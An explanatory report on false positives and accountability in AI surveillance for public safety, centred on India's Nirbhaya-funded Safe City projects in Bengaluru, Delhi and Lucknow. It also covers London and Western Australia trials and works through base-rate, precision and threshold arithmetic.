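# False Positives and Accountability in AI Systems for Public Safety and Harassment Prevention

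## What are these systems, and what are India's Safe City projects?

AI systems for public safety are software tools that analyse camera images, faces or distress signals from public places and send an alert to police or security staff when a person, object or event may need a response. Police use them in streets and markets, schools on their premises, and transport operators in stations and on buses. India has some of the largest examples, and its central government has paid for many of them in the name of women's safety.

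False positives are alerts about threats that do not exist. In response, police may send out a patrol unnecessarily, or stop, question or even arrest someone who has done nothing wrong. It is often unclear who is accountable for the mistake, because one body may have bought the software, another built it and a third acted on the alert.

### Four kinds of system

Panic buttons and safety apps rely on a person to detect danger. Someone who feels unsafe presses a button on a bus, in a street shelter or on a phone, and the device sends a call for help, usually with a location, to a control room. Operators there review alerts and decide whether to send police.

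Video analytics is software that detects objects, movements or behaviour in camera footage. Bengaluru is a southern city of more than eight million people. Citizen Matters' *Police to get massive surveillance project to make Bengaluru a ‘Safe City’*, which is based on the tender documents, reports that the city's police asked bidders for software to detect abandoned objects, fights, chain-snatching (pulling a necklace off someone and running), people running late at night, fires and potholes. The police also wanted number plate readers that raise an alarm when a stolen or wanted vehicle passes.

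Watchlist face matching compares the faces of passers-by with a stored list of wanted or suspected people. In July 2026 Delhi Police set up four face-matching units at the entrances and exits of Jantar Mantar, a protest site in the capital. Their watchlist included absconders and "history-sheeters", people with a record in police files, as The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reported.

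Software that reads facial expressions scores a face for emotions such as fear or distress, on the assumption that someone who looks frightened is in danger. Unlike face matching, which is used to find possible offenders, it is meant to find possible victims and needs no list of names. Lucknow's police proposed cameras with this software in January 2021.

### The path of one alert

Under the Bengaluru tender, a camera at a market sends its video to a data centre for storage and to a central command centre for live viewing. The video wall there can show a tenth of the 7,500 cameras at a time. Nobody is watching most of the feeds at any moment, so software sorts them first.

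For each scene or face, the software computes a score for how closely the image resembles what it is supposed to find. It raises an alert when the score is above a threshold, which someone has to choose. A lower threshold catches more real threats but also flags more harmless people.

In *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across Delhi under Safe City Project* (Niyogi, 2025), an officer says Delhi's face matching software now produces matches even for a partly visible face. The software shows the operator a percentage for how likely each match is, and local police then check the person's identity.

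*Police in India are using facial recognition software to enforce COVID restrictions* (Jain, 2022) describes a demonstration in Hyderabad in January 2022, when an official scanned a woman reporter's face with the police's phone app. Within seconds, the app returned five possible matches from the state's criminal database, three of them men. The official used a handheld device rather than a street camera, but the mechanism is much the same. A search for the nearest faces in a large database will return somebody for almost anyone, unless the threshold is high enough to reject weak matches.

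In the Bengaluru design, an operator at the command centre then sends the alert to a data terminal in a patrol car, and the nearest officers respond. They can photograph a suspect on the street and send the picture back for comparison with the criminal database, so one alert can lead to a second search, which has its own chance of error.

Officers also arrive some minutes late. *Safety first* (Singh, 2026) reports that the average response time in Delhi for 112, the emergency number, was 8 minutes 2 seconds in November 2026, down from 11 minutes 53 seconds. In eight minutes a quarrel can end and a crowd can change completely. The patrol arrives with a description from the control room, and perhaps a name from a database, and decides whether to talk to, search or arrest whoever is there.

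A panic button alerts staff directly, without a score or threshold. Bengaluru planned 50 "Safety Islands", lit shelters each with two cameras and a button. Pressing the button sets off a beacon and a local alarm, and staff in the command centre can see the person, talk to her and send a car.

### How to count the errors

Suppose a system examines 1,000 street scenes, of which 20 contain a real threat. The numbers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

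| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The 49 harmless scenes with an alert are the false positives. The 4 real threats without one are missed cases, which statisticians call false negatives. Four further terms describe the table:

- The base rate is how common real threats are among everything the system examines: 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
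- Sensitivity is the share of real threats that raise an alert: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert: 49 of 980, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are true: 16 of 65, or about 25%.

A company selling this system could truthfully advertise a false positive rate of 5%, even though its operators would find that three in four alerts are false. The first figure is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, and the second is the share of alerts that are false. People call both the "false alarm rate", so it helps to check which one a published figure refers to.

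A false positive can be either a wrong detection or an unneeded alert. A system that reports a gun when a pupil is holding a crisp packet has made a wrong detection, because there is no gun. Bengaluru has requested software that detects people running late at night. If it flags a man sprinting for the last bus, it has correctly detected what it was told to find, but the alert is unneeded because nobody is in danger. Both kinds of false positive can send a patrol to someone harmless.

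Published error figures often include only wrong detections, probably because these are easier to check. Anyone can look at the picture afterwards and see whether there was a gun, but finding out whether people were in danger means sending someone to the scene and recording what they find.

Two Delhi figures for face matching also lack a count of alerts that led nowhere, so they can't be used to calculate precision. Niyogi reported that a Delhi Police minibus with four roof cameras had identified 407 people with criminal histories in 2025 as of August. Even if every match was correct, it would still be unclear how many of the 407 the police had any reason to stop. Police in the city's North West district also credited face matching with at least 200 arrests since April 2024.

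### From the Nirbhaya Fund to eight cities

In December 2012, a group of men raped and fatally injured a young woman in Delhi. Newspapers called her Nirbhaya, "fearless". In its 2013 budget, the Indian government announced the Nirbhaya Fund for women's safety. A major focus of the fund was "innovative use of technology", as quoted in Data + Feminism Lab's *A woman's place is in a safe city*.

The government allocated Rs 1,000 crore (Rs 10 billion) in each of the first two years and nothing in the third. According to the Lab, no state used more than half of the money available to it between 2013 and 2018.

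The large camera projects came in 2018. In March that year, a junior minister told the lower house of parliament that the government had appraised "safe city" projects for eight cities, worth Rs 2,919.55 crore (then about 450 million US dollars). *Nirbhaya Fund* (2018), the written reply from the Ministry of Women and Child Development, gives the breakdown. Bengaluru (Rs 667 crore) and Delhi (Rs 663.67 crore) accounted for nearly half the total, and Chennai, Hyderabad, Ahmedabad, Mumbai, Lucknow and Kolkata shared the rest. The central government was to pay 60% and the states 40%, except in Delhi, where the central government might pay the full amount.

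The cities planned different mixes of cameras, street lighting, safer public transport and better policing, Zee News reported at the time.

By December 2024, ministries had approved Rs 8,820.67 crore of projects under the Fund, of which Rs 2,840.05 crore (32%) was for Safe City, according to the Ministry of Women and Child Development's *Nirbhaya Fund* (2024). The Lab's figure of 68% is out of date. It divides by Rs 4,357.62 crore, which the Lab describes as the 2013 allocation but which is the sum of all yearly allocations up to 2019-20.

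Safe City is still the Fund's largest single item. Fast-track courts for rape and child sexual abuse cases come next with Rs 1,952.23 crore, and the One Stop Centres, which support women who have suffered violence, have Rs 867.74 crore. The Fund's other surveillance projects include video systems in railway stations and vehicle tracking. Using April 2023 data, the Lab classed 46% of the Fund's money as surveillance and policing and 35% as help for survivors.

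Of the Rs 2,840.05 crore approved, cities had received or used Rs 1,577.76 crore (56%) by December 2024, more than six years after the programme began. The Ministry of Women and Child Development cautions that states may have spent more than they have certified, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

The home ministry sanctions the projects, but policing in India is a state responsibility, and the state governments have assigned the work to their police departments. The police identify hotspots for crimes against women and decide what to deploy there. They can upload details of the equipment they have deployed and other progress to a ministry portal, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Safe City Projects* (2023), a reply to the upper house of parliament.

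The central government therefore has better information about the projects' funding than about their results. In another reply, reproduced in Indian Bureaucracy's *Safe City Project*, the home ministry listed the sums released to each city but wrote of the projects themselves, "Specific details are not maintained in the Ministry."

### Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Lucknow

Bengaluru's first three tenders failed. Honeywell Automation India, a subsidiary of the American company Honeywell, won the fourth with a bid of Rs 496.5 crore, against an estimate of Rs 617 crore. The contract was to give the police 7,500 cameras at about 2,744 places, the command centre, the Safety Islands, ten drones and 560 body-worn cameras.

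Only some of the network's cameras can run the software at any one time. Honeywell had to supply 1,500 licences for face recognition, enough for one camera in five, and 1,000 for number plates. To meet the specification, the plate readers had to be right at least 90% of the time by day and 70% at night.

Honeywell also operates and maintains the equipment for five years, as Security Magazine's *Surveillance cameras and drones aid Bengaluru Safe City project* (2021) confirms. Citizen Matters lists contract penalties for security breaches (Rs 500,000 each), short staffing and slow repairs, but none for false alerts.

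The tender called for placing the Safety Islands in "vulnerable places" such as slums and the neighbourhoods of industrial labourers, so poorer residents would live with more of this equipment than others.

The contract allowed two years for installation, so the work was due to finish around the end of 2023. When Citizen Matters asked about its progress, the police said only that it was under way.

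In Hyderabad, the Safe City cameras are a small addition to a much larger network. After two bombings in 2013, the city rushed to install 5,000 cameras, and by 2022 there were nearly 700,000 in and around it, Jain reported. A 20-storey command centre that cost 75 million dollars opened in August 2022. Srinivas (2026) reported in *Anand Reviews Safe City Project, Focuses on AI, Smart Surveillance* that the Safe City project had 2,306 cameras working in July 2026 and another 862 being installed, which together equal less than 1% of the 2022 total.

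Lucknow, the capital of Uttar Pradesh, has one of the smaller budgets. The home ministry approved Rs 194.44 crore in November 2018, on the usual 60:40 split (Press Information Bureau, *MHA approves Rs.194.44 crore Safe City Project for Lucknow*, 2018).

### Delhi and its idle cameras

Delhi's plan was the most ambitious. *Use of technology by Police Department*, a 2018 police slide deck hosted by Geospatial World, describes about 10,000 new cameras at 3,758 locations, with advanced video analytics on about half of the cameras. It also describes face recognition and links to about 4,300 older cameras. Deccan Herald reported that the plan also included patrol vans for women's safety, with screens showing live camera feeds.

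Delhi Police run the project, but the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government computing institute, builds it for them using contractors. ThePrint's *RailTel awarded work order for Rs 220.55 cr under ‘Safe City Project’* reported that RailTel, a state-owned telecoms company, won the order for the network that carries the video. Drishti IAS, a study site for civil service candidates, also names NEC India as a contractor. A wrong alert in Delhi may therefore pass through equipment from several organisations before it reaches an officer.

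In July 2025, the newspaper Patriot reported that Delhi had 19,431 police cameras, 10,000 of them from the Safe City project, citing the police's response to a right-to-information request. A senior officer told the reporter anonymously that almost none of the Safe City cameras were working, because the police had not yet trained officers to use them. On this basis, *Delhi's 'Safe City' drive* (Niyogi, 2025) described thousands of cameras as defunct.

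The district figures in the same article complicate this. In Shahdara, in the east of the city, only 32 of 1,558 cameras worked, but the ten other districts and police units that gave a count reported that 97% of their cameras worked. The eleven counts total 10,559 working cameras. If 10,000 of the city's 19,431 cameras belonged to Safe City, only 9,431 did not, so at least about 1,100 Safe City cameras must have been working in the sense the districts used.

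The districts and the officer probably meant different things. A camera can have power and a picture even when nobody is operating the system meant to turn that picture into alerts. If so, most of Delhi's Safe City cameras were idle rather than broken, with Shahdara an exception or at least unexplained. An idle camera would have helped a woman in trouble in front of it little more than a broken one.

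Later official figures support the officer on the main point. In February 2026 Amit Shah, the home minister, opened the first phase of the project, including the central command centre. By then 2,100 of the 10,000 cameras were live, and the police had connected more than 15,000 older ones, according to his website. The site gives the cost of the first phase as about Rs 857 crore, while UNI's *Shah dedicates C4I Centre to Delhi* gives the same figure for the command centre alone. Either way, it is more than the Rs 664 crore the government appraised for the whole Delhi project in 2018.

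Construction continued through 2026. In November, Singh reported over 6,000 cameras in Delhi's public parks and a police list of 19,822 "dark spots" still to be covered, but did not say which of these belong to Safe City. The same month, residents' associations in East Delhi complained that some neighbourhood cameras were broken and that nobody regularly monitored others. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, which reported the complaint, does not link it to Safe City either.

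When Delhi police reported their face matching arrests in August 2025, the software was still on trial in two districts and much of C-DAC's hardware was switched off. The arrests came from a pilot, so they are little evidence of how the full network performs.

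## How does software decide that someone is in danger?

Software infers danger from what a camera can record, such as where a person is standing, how she moves or what her face looks like. People decide in advance which of these observations should trigger an alert, and many false positives start with that decision. For example, the software may correctly detect a raised arm but send an alert about someone who is hailing a taxi.

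### From video to alert

Video analytics typically works in five steps:

1. Find people and objects. A neural network, trained on many labelled pictures, draws a box around each thing it recognises in a frame (one still image from the video). Each box gets a label such as "person" or "bag" and a score for how well the picture fits the label.
2. Track them. The software links boxes that overlap or look alike from one frame to the next, so that each person has a path through the scene. It may mix up the paths when two people cross or someone walks behind a pillar.
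3. Estimate body pose. Another network marks joints such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, which reduces a person to a moving stick figure.
4. Classify the action, or score how unusual it is. A classifier scores a few seconds of movement for how closely they resemble the examples in its training, such as fights or falls.
5. Compare the score with the threshold for an alert.

Some alerts depend only on where a person is and how long they have been there. Transport for London (TfL) tested detection software at Willesden Green Underground station from October 2022 to September 2023. TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* lists rules for detecting someone who stands over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds, sits on a bench for more than 10 minutes, or loiters in the ticket hall for more than 15 minutes. TfL based some of these times on how people had behaved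 before suicide attempts on its network. The station's cameras were about 20 years old and produced poor images, so for most rules the team also had to mark out a small area of the image. The software was unlikely to detect anything outside that area.

A mistake at one step carries over to the next. If each of the first four steps worked 95% of the time, and their failures were independent, all four would work together only 81% of the time. (The 95% is invented.)

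Some software scores how unusual a scene is, so its developers don't have to define every threat. One method is trained on videos each labeled "crime" or "normal", without being given the time of the crime. Training adjusts the scores until the highest-scoring moment in a crime video scores above the highest-scoring moment in a normal one. The scores depend a lot on which normal videos were used, so a wedding procession may score high if none of those videos contained one.

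### Asking a model about the picture

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and produces a written answer. An operator who is looking for fights can type "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" instead of collecting examples and training a detector on them. This is much more flexible, but the model may answer yes when there is no fight.

In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) measured how often four such models report crime in normal footage. They took one frame per second from 50 normal videos and asked each model about 13 crimes, from arson to vandalism, in three phrasings each. This gave 1,950 combinations of video, crime and phrasing per model. They also checked 5,909 frames from 65 crime videos by hand and marked those in which the crime was visible.

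| Model | Normal videos: combinations with at least one false "yes" | Crime videos: frames without visible crime that got a "yes" | Crime videos: frames with visible crime that got a "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.5% | 6% | 25% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 10% | 18% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 39% | 55% | 78% |
| InstructBLIP | 62% | 82% | 95% |

InstructBLIP has by far the highest sensitivity, but only because it answers yes to almost everything. It reported an average of eight of the 13 crimes per normal video. Qwen2.5-VL rarely raises a false alert but misses three quarters of the frames that show a crime. It returned at least one yes for only 23% of the videos of shootings.

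Even Qwen's 1.5% false-alert rate would be higher in practice, because a city would want to check for all 13 crimes at once. The 1.5% is 30 combinations of video, crime and phrasing, or about ten for each phrasing. If those ten fell in ten different videos, one normal video in five would raise a false alert. A street camera records all day, so it would have many more chances to raise one.

All four models did worse on the crime-free frames of crime videos than on normal videos, probably because the moments before and after a robbery show the same people in the same place, often behaving oddly.

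Cavasin and colleagues conclude that their most reliable model, Qwen, flagged relevant activity in more than 66% of crime videos while cutting review time by over 85%. The 66% figure is generous because it counts a video if the model flags any frame, even one where nothing is happening.

The wording of the question also matters. When asked whether a frame showed something that "could be interpreted as" the crime, LLaVA returned "uncertain" for 80% of the hand-checked frames. The researchers counted those answers as no alert.

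The figures in the table include every yes answer, whatever its confidence score. In use, the system would pass on only the answers with the highest scores, so an operator would see fewer false alerts. But the score reflects how likely the model was to produce the words of its answer, and the researchers caution that it isn't the probability of a crime.

All four models are small and date from 2023 to 2025. Larger current models may well do better, but cost is a reason to expect city networks to use small ones. On the researchers' graphics card, Qwen took about 0.145 seconds to answer one question about a frame. At that rate, thirteen questions would take about 1.9 seconds, so one card could not keep up with a single camera at one frame per second.

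The test setup also examined each frame separately. A single frame can show a gun or a fire, but not whether one person has been following another for ten minutes.

### Matching a face with a watchlist

Watchlist face matching identifies people regardless of what they are doing. The software finds a face, adjusts it to a standard position and size, and runs it through a neural network that converts it into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Engineers train the network on many photographs of each person so that pictures of the same person give similar lists and pictures of different people don't.

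A common measure of how similar two lists *a* and *b* are is

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* · *b* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |*a*| is the square root of *a* · *a*. The similarity is 1 when the lists are identical and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

Suppose the threshold is 0.60, and a passer-by scores 0.71 against one face on the watchlist and 0.58 against another. The software reports only the first match. At a threshold of 0.55 it would report both, and at least one would be wrong unless both faces belong to the same person.

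A similarity of 0.71 doesn't mean a 71% chance that the two faces belong to the same person. That chance also depends on how many people pass the camera and how many of them are on the list. Delhi's operators see a percentage next to each match. If that percentage is a similarity score in another form, they could think a weak match is more certain than it is.

British Transport Police began testing live facial recognition at London stations in 2026. Their watchlist includes people wanted for sexual offences, robbery and knife crime, according to TfL's *British Transport Police trialling live facial recognition at Transport for London stations* (2026). At London Bridge, the software scans faces inside a marked "recognition zone", and an officer reviews each suggested match before deciding whether to step in, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in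 early tests*.

Lucknow's tender called for links to databases of registered sex offenders, missing persons and people with a record of crimes against women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Watched but Unprotected* (2025), a story by the Indian news site The Wire. It is unclear how many of these links exist.

Accounts also differ on how many of the city's cameras have face recognition. Lokmat Times' *Lucknow under AI-enabled camera surveillance now* (2024) reported that all 1,000 had it. A technician at Allied Digital Services, the contractor that maintains the system, told The Wire that 700 cameras ran AI software and only 100 of those had face recognition. His figure is more specific, and he works with the system.

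Even a correct match shows only that someone is on a list. A man with an old conviction will raise an alert while walking to work, but a stalker nobody has reported won't.

### What the software detects instead of harassment

Stalking and sexual harassment are not among the 13 crimes in the VESSI test, and they are much harder to recognise by sight than arson. A man walking close behind a woman may be following her, or he may be her brother. Whether a hand on her arm is harassment depends on whether she wants it there. Her words would often make this clear, but many cameras, including those at Willesden Green, record no sound.

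Designers choose a visible stand-in that often accompanies the threat. TfL originally wanted to detect aggression at Willesden Green but didn't have the training data, so it settled for detecting raised arms, which it describes as common in acts of aggression.

Staff who felt threatened and couldn't reach a radio could also use the rule to alert the supervisor by raising both arms. Used this way, the camera works like a panic button, and raised arms are a more dependable sign of danger because the person is making the signal on purpose.

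Lucknow's police wrote a list of scenarios to train their software. In January 2021 the police commissioner, D.K. Thakur, put the number at 40 to 45. The project's tender gave it as 40, according to DroneDJ's *Indian state's drone surveillance, facial recognition program worries privacy advocates*, which cites the technology news site Medianama. The story that the Pulitzer Center carried in 2025 gives 45.

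The table below gives eight examples. The smokers and the men in "shadow areas" come from DroneDJ's account of the tender, and the rest come from the Pulitzer Center's report. The middle column is an inference from what cameras can measure, because neither account explains how the detectors work.

| Situation | Likely stand-in | Harmless case that looks the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stalking | One person's path stays close behind another's | Two strangers walking to the same bus stop |
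| Fighting | Fast arm movements between people close together | Friends play-fighting |
| Hand-waving | A raised, moving arm | Someone hailing an autorickshaw |
| Groups of smokers where many women pass | Several people standing together with cigarettes | Colleagues on a break |
| Men in "shadow areas", such as outside ladies' toilets | A person who looks male, the place, and perhaps the time he spends there | A man waiting for his wife |
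| Road blockages (no. 36) | People or vehicles that have stopped in the road | A broken-down bus |
| Crowd formation (no. 44) | The number of people in an area | A queue outside a temple |
| People on bail (nos. 21 and 22) | A face match | Someone on bail going shopping |

Some of these scenarios have little to do with women's safety. Activists told The Wire that police could use the ones about crowds and roadblocks against protesters.

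Better software would help with only some of the harmless cases. It could tell play-fighting from a real fight, at least most of the time. But the man outside the toilets fits the rule the police asked for, so even a perfect detector would flag him every time. Only a different rule would prevent that alert.

The software raises no alert for a threat that matches none of its rules. In March 2025, an autorickshaw driver in Lucknow took a 32-year-old woman 35 km off her route, where he and his brother allegedly raped and murdered her. The vehicle had no number plate and passed 163 cameras, several of them running the AI software. An investigating officer told The Wire anonymously that none had produced a real-time alert that could have helped. The list of scenarios did not include a missing number plate. The abduction itself also has no obvious visible sign that a rule could use, since an autorickshaw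 carrying a woman against her will may look like any other from outside.

### Lucknow's plan to read expressions

In 2021, Lucknow's police proposed cameras that would look for fear in women's faces. Thakur said the police would install five at each of 200 "hotspots", places that many women visit or have complained about, The Hindu reported. He gave the example of a woman being chased. The camera would detect the change in her expression and alert the nearest police vehicle before she had time to call.

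The police were trying to solve a real problem, since a woman in danger may be unable to reach a phone or panic button. Software that looks for signs of danger such as running or waving would miss someone who freezes. If faces reliably showed fear, and fear reliably meant danger, cameras that read faces could help women who have no other way to raise an alarm.

The main scientific objection is that facial expressions don't reliably show what people feel. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues published a large review of the research. According to The Washington Informer's summary of the review, people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and often scowl when they are not. Software that treated a scowl as a sign of anger would therefore miss most angry people and flag many who aren't angry. The rate for fear may be different.

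Anupam Guha, an AI researcher at the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, went further and said that expressions "say nothing about the internal mental state of humans". The review doesn't support a claim that strong, because it allowed that some emotions might have typical expressions. Even a weak link between expression and emotion carries some information, but it isn't enough to justify sending a police car, especially when the software is scanning everyone who walks past.

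A woman in danger may hide her fear to avoid provoking the man threatening her, and software can't analyze her expression if her face is covered or turned away from the camera.

Even if the software read emotions perfectly, it could not tell why someone was upset. Speaking to The Wire, Anja Kovacs, who founded the Internet Democracy Project, a research group in India, asked what would happen if a woman had just heard of a death in her family. The Internet Democracy Project quotes Anushka Jain of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, giving the example of someone getting upset while talking to a friend. An alert would be unnecessary in either case.

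The feature probably never went into use. Soon after the announcement, Nilabja Choudhury, a senior Lucknow officer, told Indian Masterminds that the project was "still in the pipeline" and that the police were weighing its pros and cons.

The city installed about as many cameras as planned. The technician from Allied Digital Services counted around 1,061 at 221 places, or nearly five at each. He described software that detects actions such as fighting, stalking and hand-waving, and matches faces on some cameras, but he didn't mention facial expressions. NITI Aayog's *Indian Tech Company Uses Predictive AI to Transform CCTV Surveillance* profiles Graymatics, which supplies Lucknow's video analytics. The profile lists accidents, violent altercations, overcrowding, fires and "suspicious behavior", but doesn't mention expressions either.

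### Learning from staged incidents

Recordings of real attacks are scarce, so developers often stage attacks. TfL's team spent many days at Willesden Green station acting out the behaviour they wanted the software to detect. To test weapon detection, a police firearms officer carried a machete and a handgun around the station outside opening hours.

A neural network learns whatever distinguishes its training examples, which may not be what its designers intended. If every training picture of a machete shows a man holding it in plain view in a nearly empty station, the network may rely on those conditions. A real attacker may hold a knife low or half under a coat, and other passengers may block the camera's view. Volunteers acting out a fight are also trying not to hurt each other, so they probably move differently from people who are really fighting.

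Tests on staged incidents have the same problem. TfL was pleased with how the software handled the officer's weapons. The system logged six weapon alerts, but TfL's counts include the simulations, and there was no real weapon incident during the trial. The alerts are not evidence that the software would detect a weapon in an attacker's hands. Tests at night would also miss some daytime problems. Direct sunlight on the cameras made detection worse, and strong shadows over the benches confused some of the detectors.

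Fare evasion was easier because it happened every day. The team watched hours of recordings, noted the cases the software had missed and used them to retrain it. The number of alerts then rose sharply.

In ordinary use, the software also produced false positives when parents and children went through the ticket gates together. The team marked those alerts as invalid and set the software to ignore anyone shorter than the gate. They could not refine the weapon detector in the same way because they had no recordings of real attacks at the station.

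## Why can an accurate detector produce mostly false alerts?

Real threats are rare, and a city's cameras scan a large number of harmless people. Even if the detector wrongly flags only a tiny share of them, these false alerts can far outnumber the real threats it finds.

### Working out precision

Precision, the share of alerts that are true, depends on the sensitivity *s*, the false positive rate *f* and the base rate *b*. Suppose a system examines *N* cases. Of these, *b* × *N* are real threats, and *s* × *b* × *N* of them raise an alert. The other (1 − *b*) × *N* cases are harmless, and *f* × (1 − *b*) × *N* of them raise one too. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts makes *N* cancel out:

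precision = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

This is a form of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence.

In a hypothetical city, cameras record 1,000,000 passages a day, where a passage is one person walking past one camera. Twenty passages involve a real incident. With a sensitivity of 90%, the software catches 18 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.5%, it also raises an alert for about 5,000 of the 999,980 harmless passages. This means 18 of about 5,018 alerts are correct, a precision of about 0.4%.

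The control room would receive an alert every 17 seconds, day and night. If operators spent two minutes on each, reviewing them would take about 21 eight-hour shifts a day.

A much better detector helps less than one might expect:

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 18 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.05% | 18 | 500 | 3.5% |
| 0.0018% | 18 | 18 | 50% |

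Half of the alerts would be true only if the software flagged no more than one in 55,000 harmless passages. Catching all 20 incidents instead of 18 would leave precision at 0.4%, so almost all of the improvement has to come from lowering the false positive rate.

The same formula can be rearranged to give the number of true alerts per false alert, (*s* / *f*) × (*b* / (1 − *b*)). The ratio *s* / *f* is the likelihood ratio. In the example it is 180, so a real incident is 180 times as likely to raise an alert as a harmless passage. But harmless passages outnumber incidents by about 50,000 to 1, so the detector raises about 278 false alerts for every true one.

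*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this to the risk scores that American judges consult when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. If 3% of defendants would be rearrested for a violent crime, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time. Pollanen puts the ratio for current tools between 2 and 6. The detector in the invented city would need a ratio of about 50,000, because street incidents are much rarer.

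Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000 for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most such detectors still raised a false alarm for around one in a hundred harmless events.

With face matching, the false positive rate also grows with the length of the watchlist, because each extra face is another chance of a false match. Suppose a passer-by has a one in 100 million chance of being mistaken for any particular person on the list. If the list has 10,000 people, the chance of at least one false match is about one in 10,000, so a million passers-by would produce about 100 false matches. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) argues more generally that in large populations even extremely rare coincidences become certain.

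### What "99% accurate" can mean

Accuracy usually means the share of all cases that a system gets right. When threats are as rare as in the example, it mostly measures how often harmless people pass without an alert. The detector in the example makes 5,002 mistakes in a million passages, so it is 99.5% accurate. A detector that is switched off misses all 20 incidents but makes no other mistakes, so it is 99.998% accurate.

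An advertised "99%" could also be either the sensitivity or the share of harmless cases that raise no alert. If it is the latter, the false positive rate is 1%, and the hypothetical city would get 10,000 false alerts a day.

Bengaluru requires number plate readers to be 90% accurate by day and 70% at night, but these figures also don't give the false positive rate, because a misread plate raises an alarm only if the wrong reading happens to match a stolen or wanted vehicle. The requirement is more informative about missed cases, since up to three in ten wanted cars could pass a camera at night without being read correctly.

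Researchers often publish a detector's AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen real threat higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. The AUC doesn't change when threats become rarer, but the share of alerts that are correct can fall sharply. According to Pollanen, a tool with an AUC of 0.70 might be right in about 70% of its alerts when half of all cases are real threats, but in only about 10% when 3% are.

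The error rate reported for police face matching depends heavily on whether false alerts are divided by the number of faces scanned or by the number of alerts. Fortune (2020) reported that London's Metropolitan Police put its system's false positive rate at 0.1%, while an independent evaluation found it was inaccurate 81% of the time. Both figures can be correct. If the system scans a crowd of 100,000 people, a 0.1% rate produces 100 false alerts. If it also correctly identifies 23 people on the watchlist, 100 of its 123 alerts, or 81%, are false.

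In 2026, police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial and counted 292 alerts, nine of them incorrect. Western Australia Police's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the error rate as 0.00065%, which is incorrect alerts as a share of faces scanned. As a share of alerts, the error rate is 3.1%. Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026) reports that Civil Liberties Australia disputes the police's way of calculating it. Most of the alerts were correct matches, so a system can avoid producing mostly false alerts even when the base rate is low, but only if its false positive rate is extremely low.

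Two London trials produced false alerts at about the same rate per face but had very different results. According to the Metropolitan Police, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras in Croydon, south London, with one false alert in total and an arrest every 35 minutes. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that the first 330,000 faces at London railway stations produced one false alert and no correct ones. British Transport Police use the NEC NeoFace M40 algorithm at the stations, and according to a WA Government document, the Metropolitan Police also use it.

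The most likely explanation is that far fewer people on the watchlist walked past the station cameras. According to EC1 Echo, British Transport Police said they had deliberately set a high bar for the kinds of offender they were looking for. A short list of serious offenders is easier to justify than a long one, but it also lowers the base rate.

### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold means fewer false alerts but more missed cases. These figures for the invented city show how the choice might look:

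| Threshold | Incidents caught, of 20 | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 5,000 | 0.4% |
| Medium | 14 | 500 | 2.7% |
| High | 8 | 20 | 29% |

The trade-off can be much worse. *TRIM* (2026) tested software that monitors a 3D object detector. Catching half of its target cases meant falsely flagging 24% of the others. Catching 90% meant falsely flagging 64%, and at 99% the software was barely better than flagging everything.

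The right threshold depends on what the alerts are for. Rob Watts, president of the face-matching company Corsight AI, told Biometric Update that a shopping centre with 40 million visitors a year wants alerts only when the software is very certain. Police chasing an armed murderer would want to look at weaker matches too.

Decision theory offers a rule for this. Let *H* be the harm done by a needless response, *L* the harm done by missing a real case, and *p* the probability that an alert is real. Responding carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *H*, and ignoring the alert carries *p* × *L*. Responding is better when *p* × *L* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which rearranges to

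*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*)

If a missed case is fifty times as harmful as a needless response, responding is justified when the chance that an alert is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A control room could then be right to respond even if 49 of every 50 alerts are false, so low precision alone doesn't show that a system is useless.

The rule applies to each alert, though, and average precision can be above 2% even when some alerts are less likely than that to be real. The medium threshold has a precision of 2.7%, but compared with the high threshold it adds six true alerts and 480 false ones, so only 1.2% of the extra alerts are real. With these numbers, the high threshold does less total harm, even though it misses 12 of the 20 incidents. The medium threshold would be better if a missed case were a hundred times as harmful as a needless response.

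*H* also depends on what people do after an alert. The next table is based on invented values, including 1,000 units of harm for a missed case.

| Response | Harm if needless | Respond if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Phone a station supervisor and ask for a look | 1 | 0.1% |
| Send an officer to talk to the person | 20 | 2% |
| Stop the person at gunpoint | 500 | 33% |

An alert from the original detector, with a precision of 0.4%, would justify the phone call but neither of the other responses. Even at the high threshold, where precision is 29%, an alert would not justify an armed stop. The call can also change the probability that the alert is correct. If the supervisor sees a fight, it is reasonable to send officers, but if she sees two friends hugging, no further response is needed.

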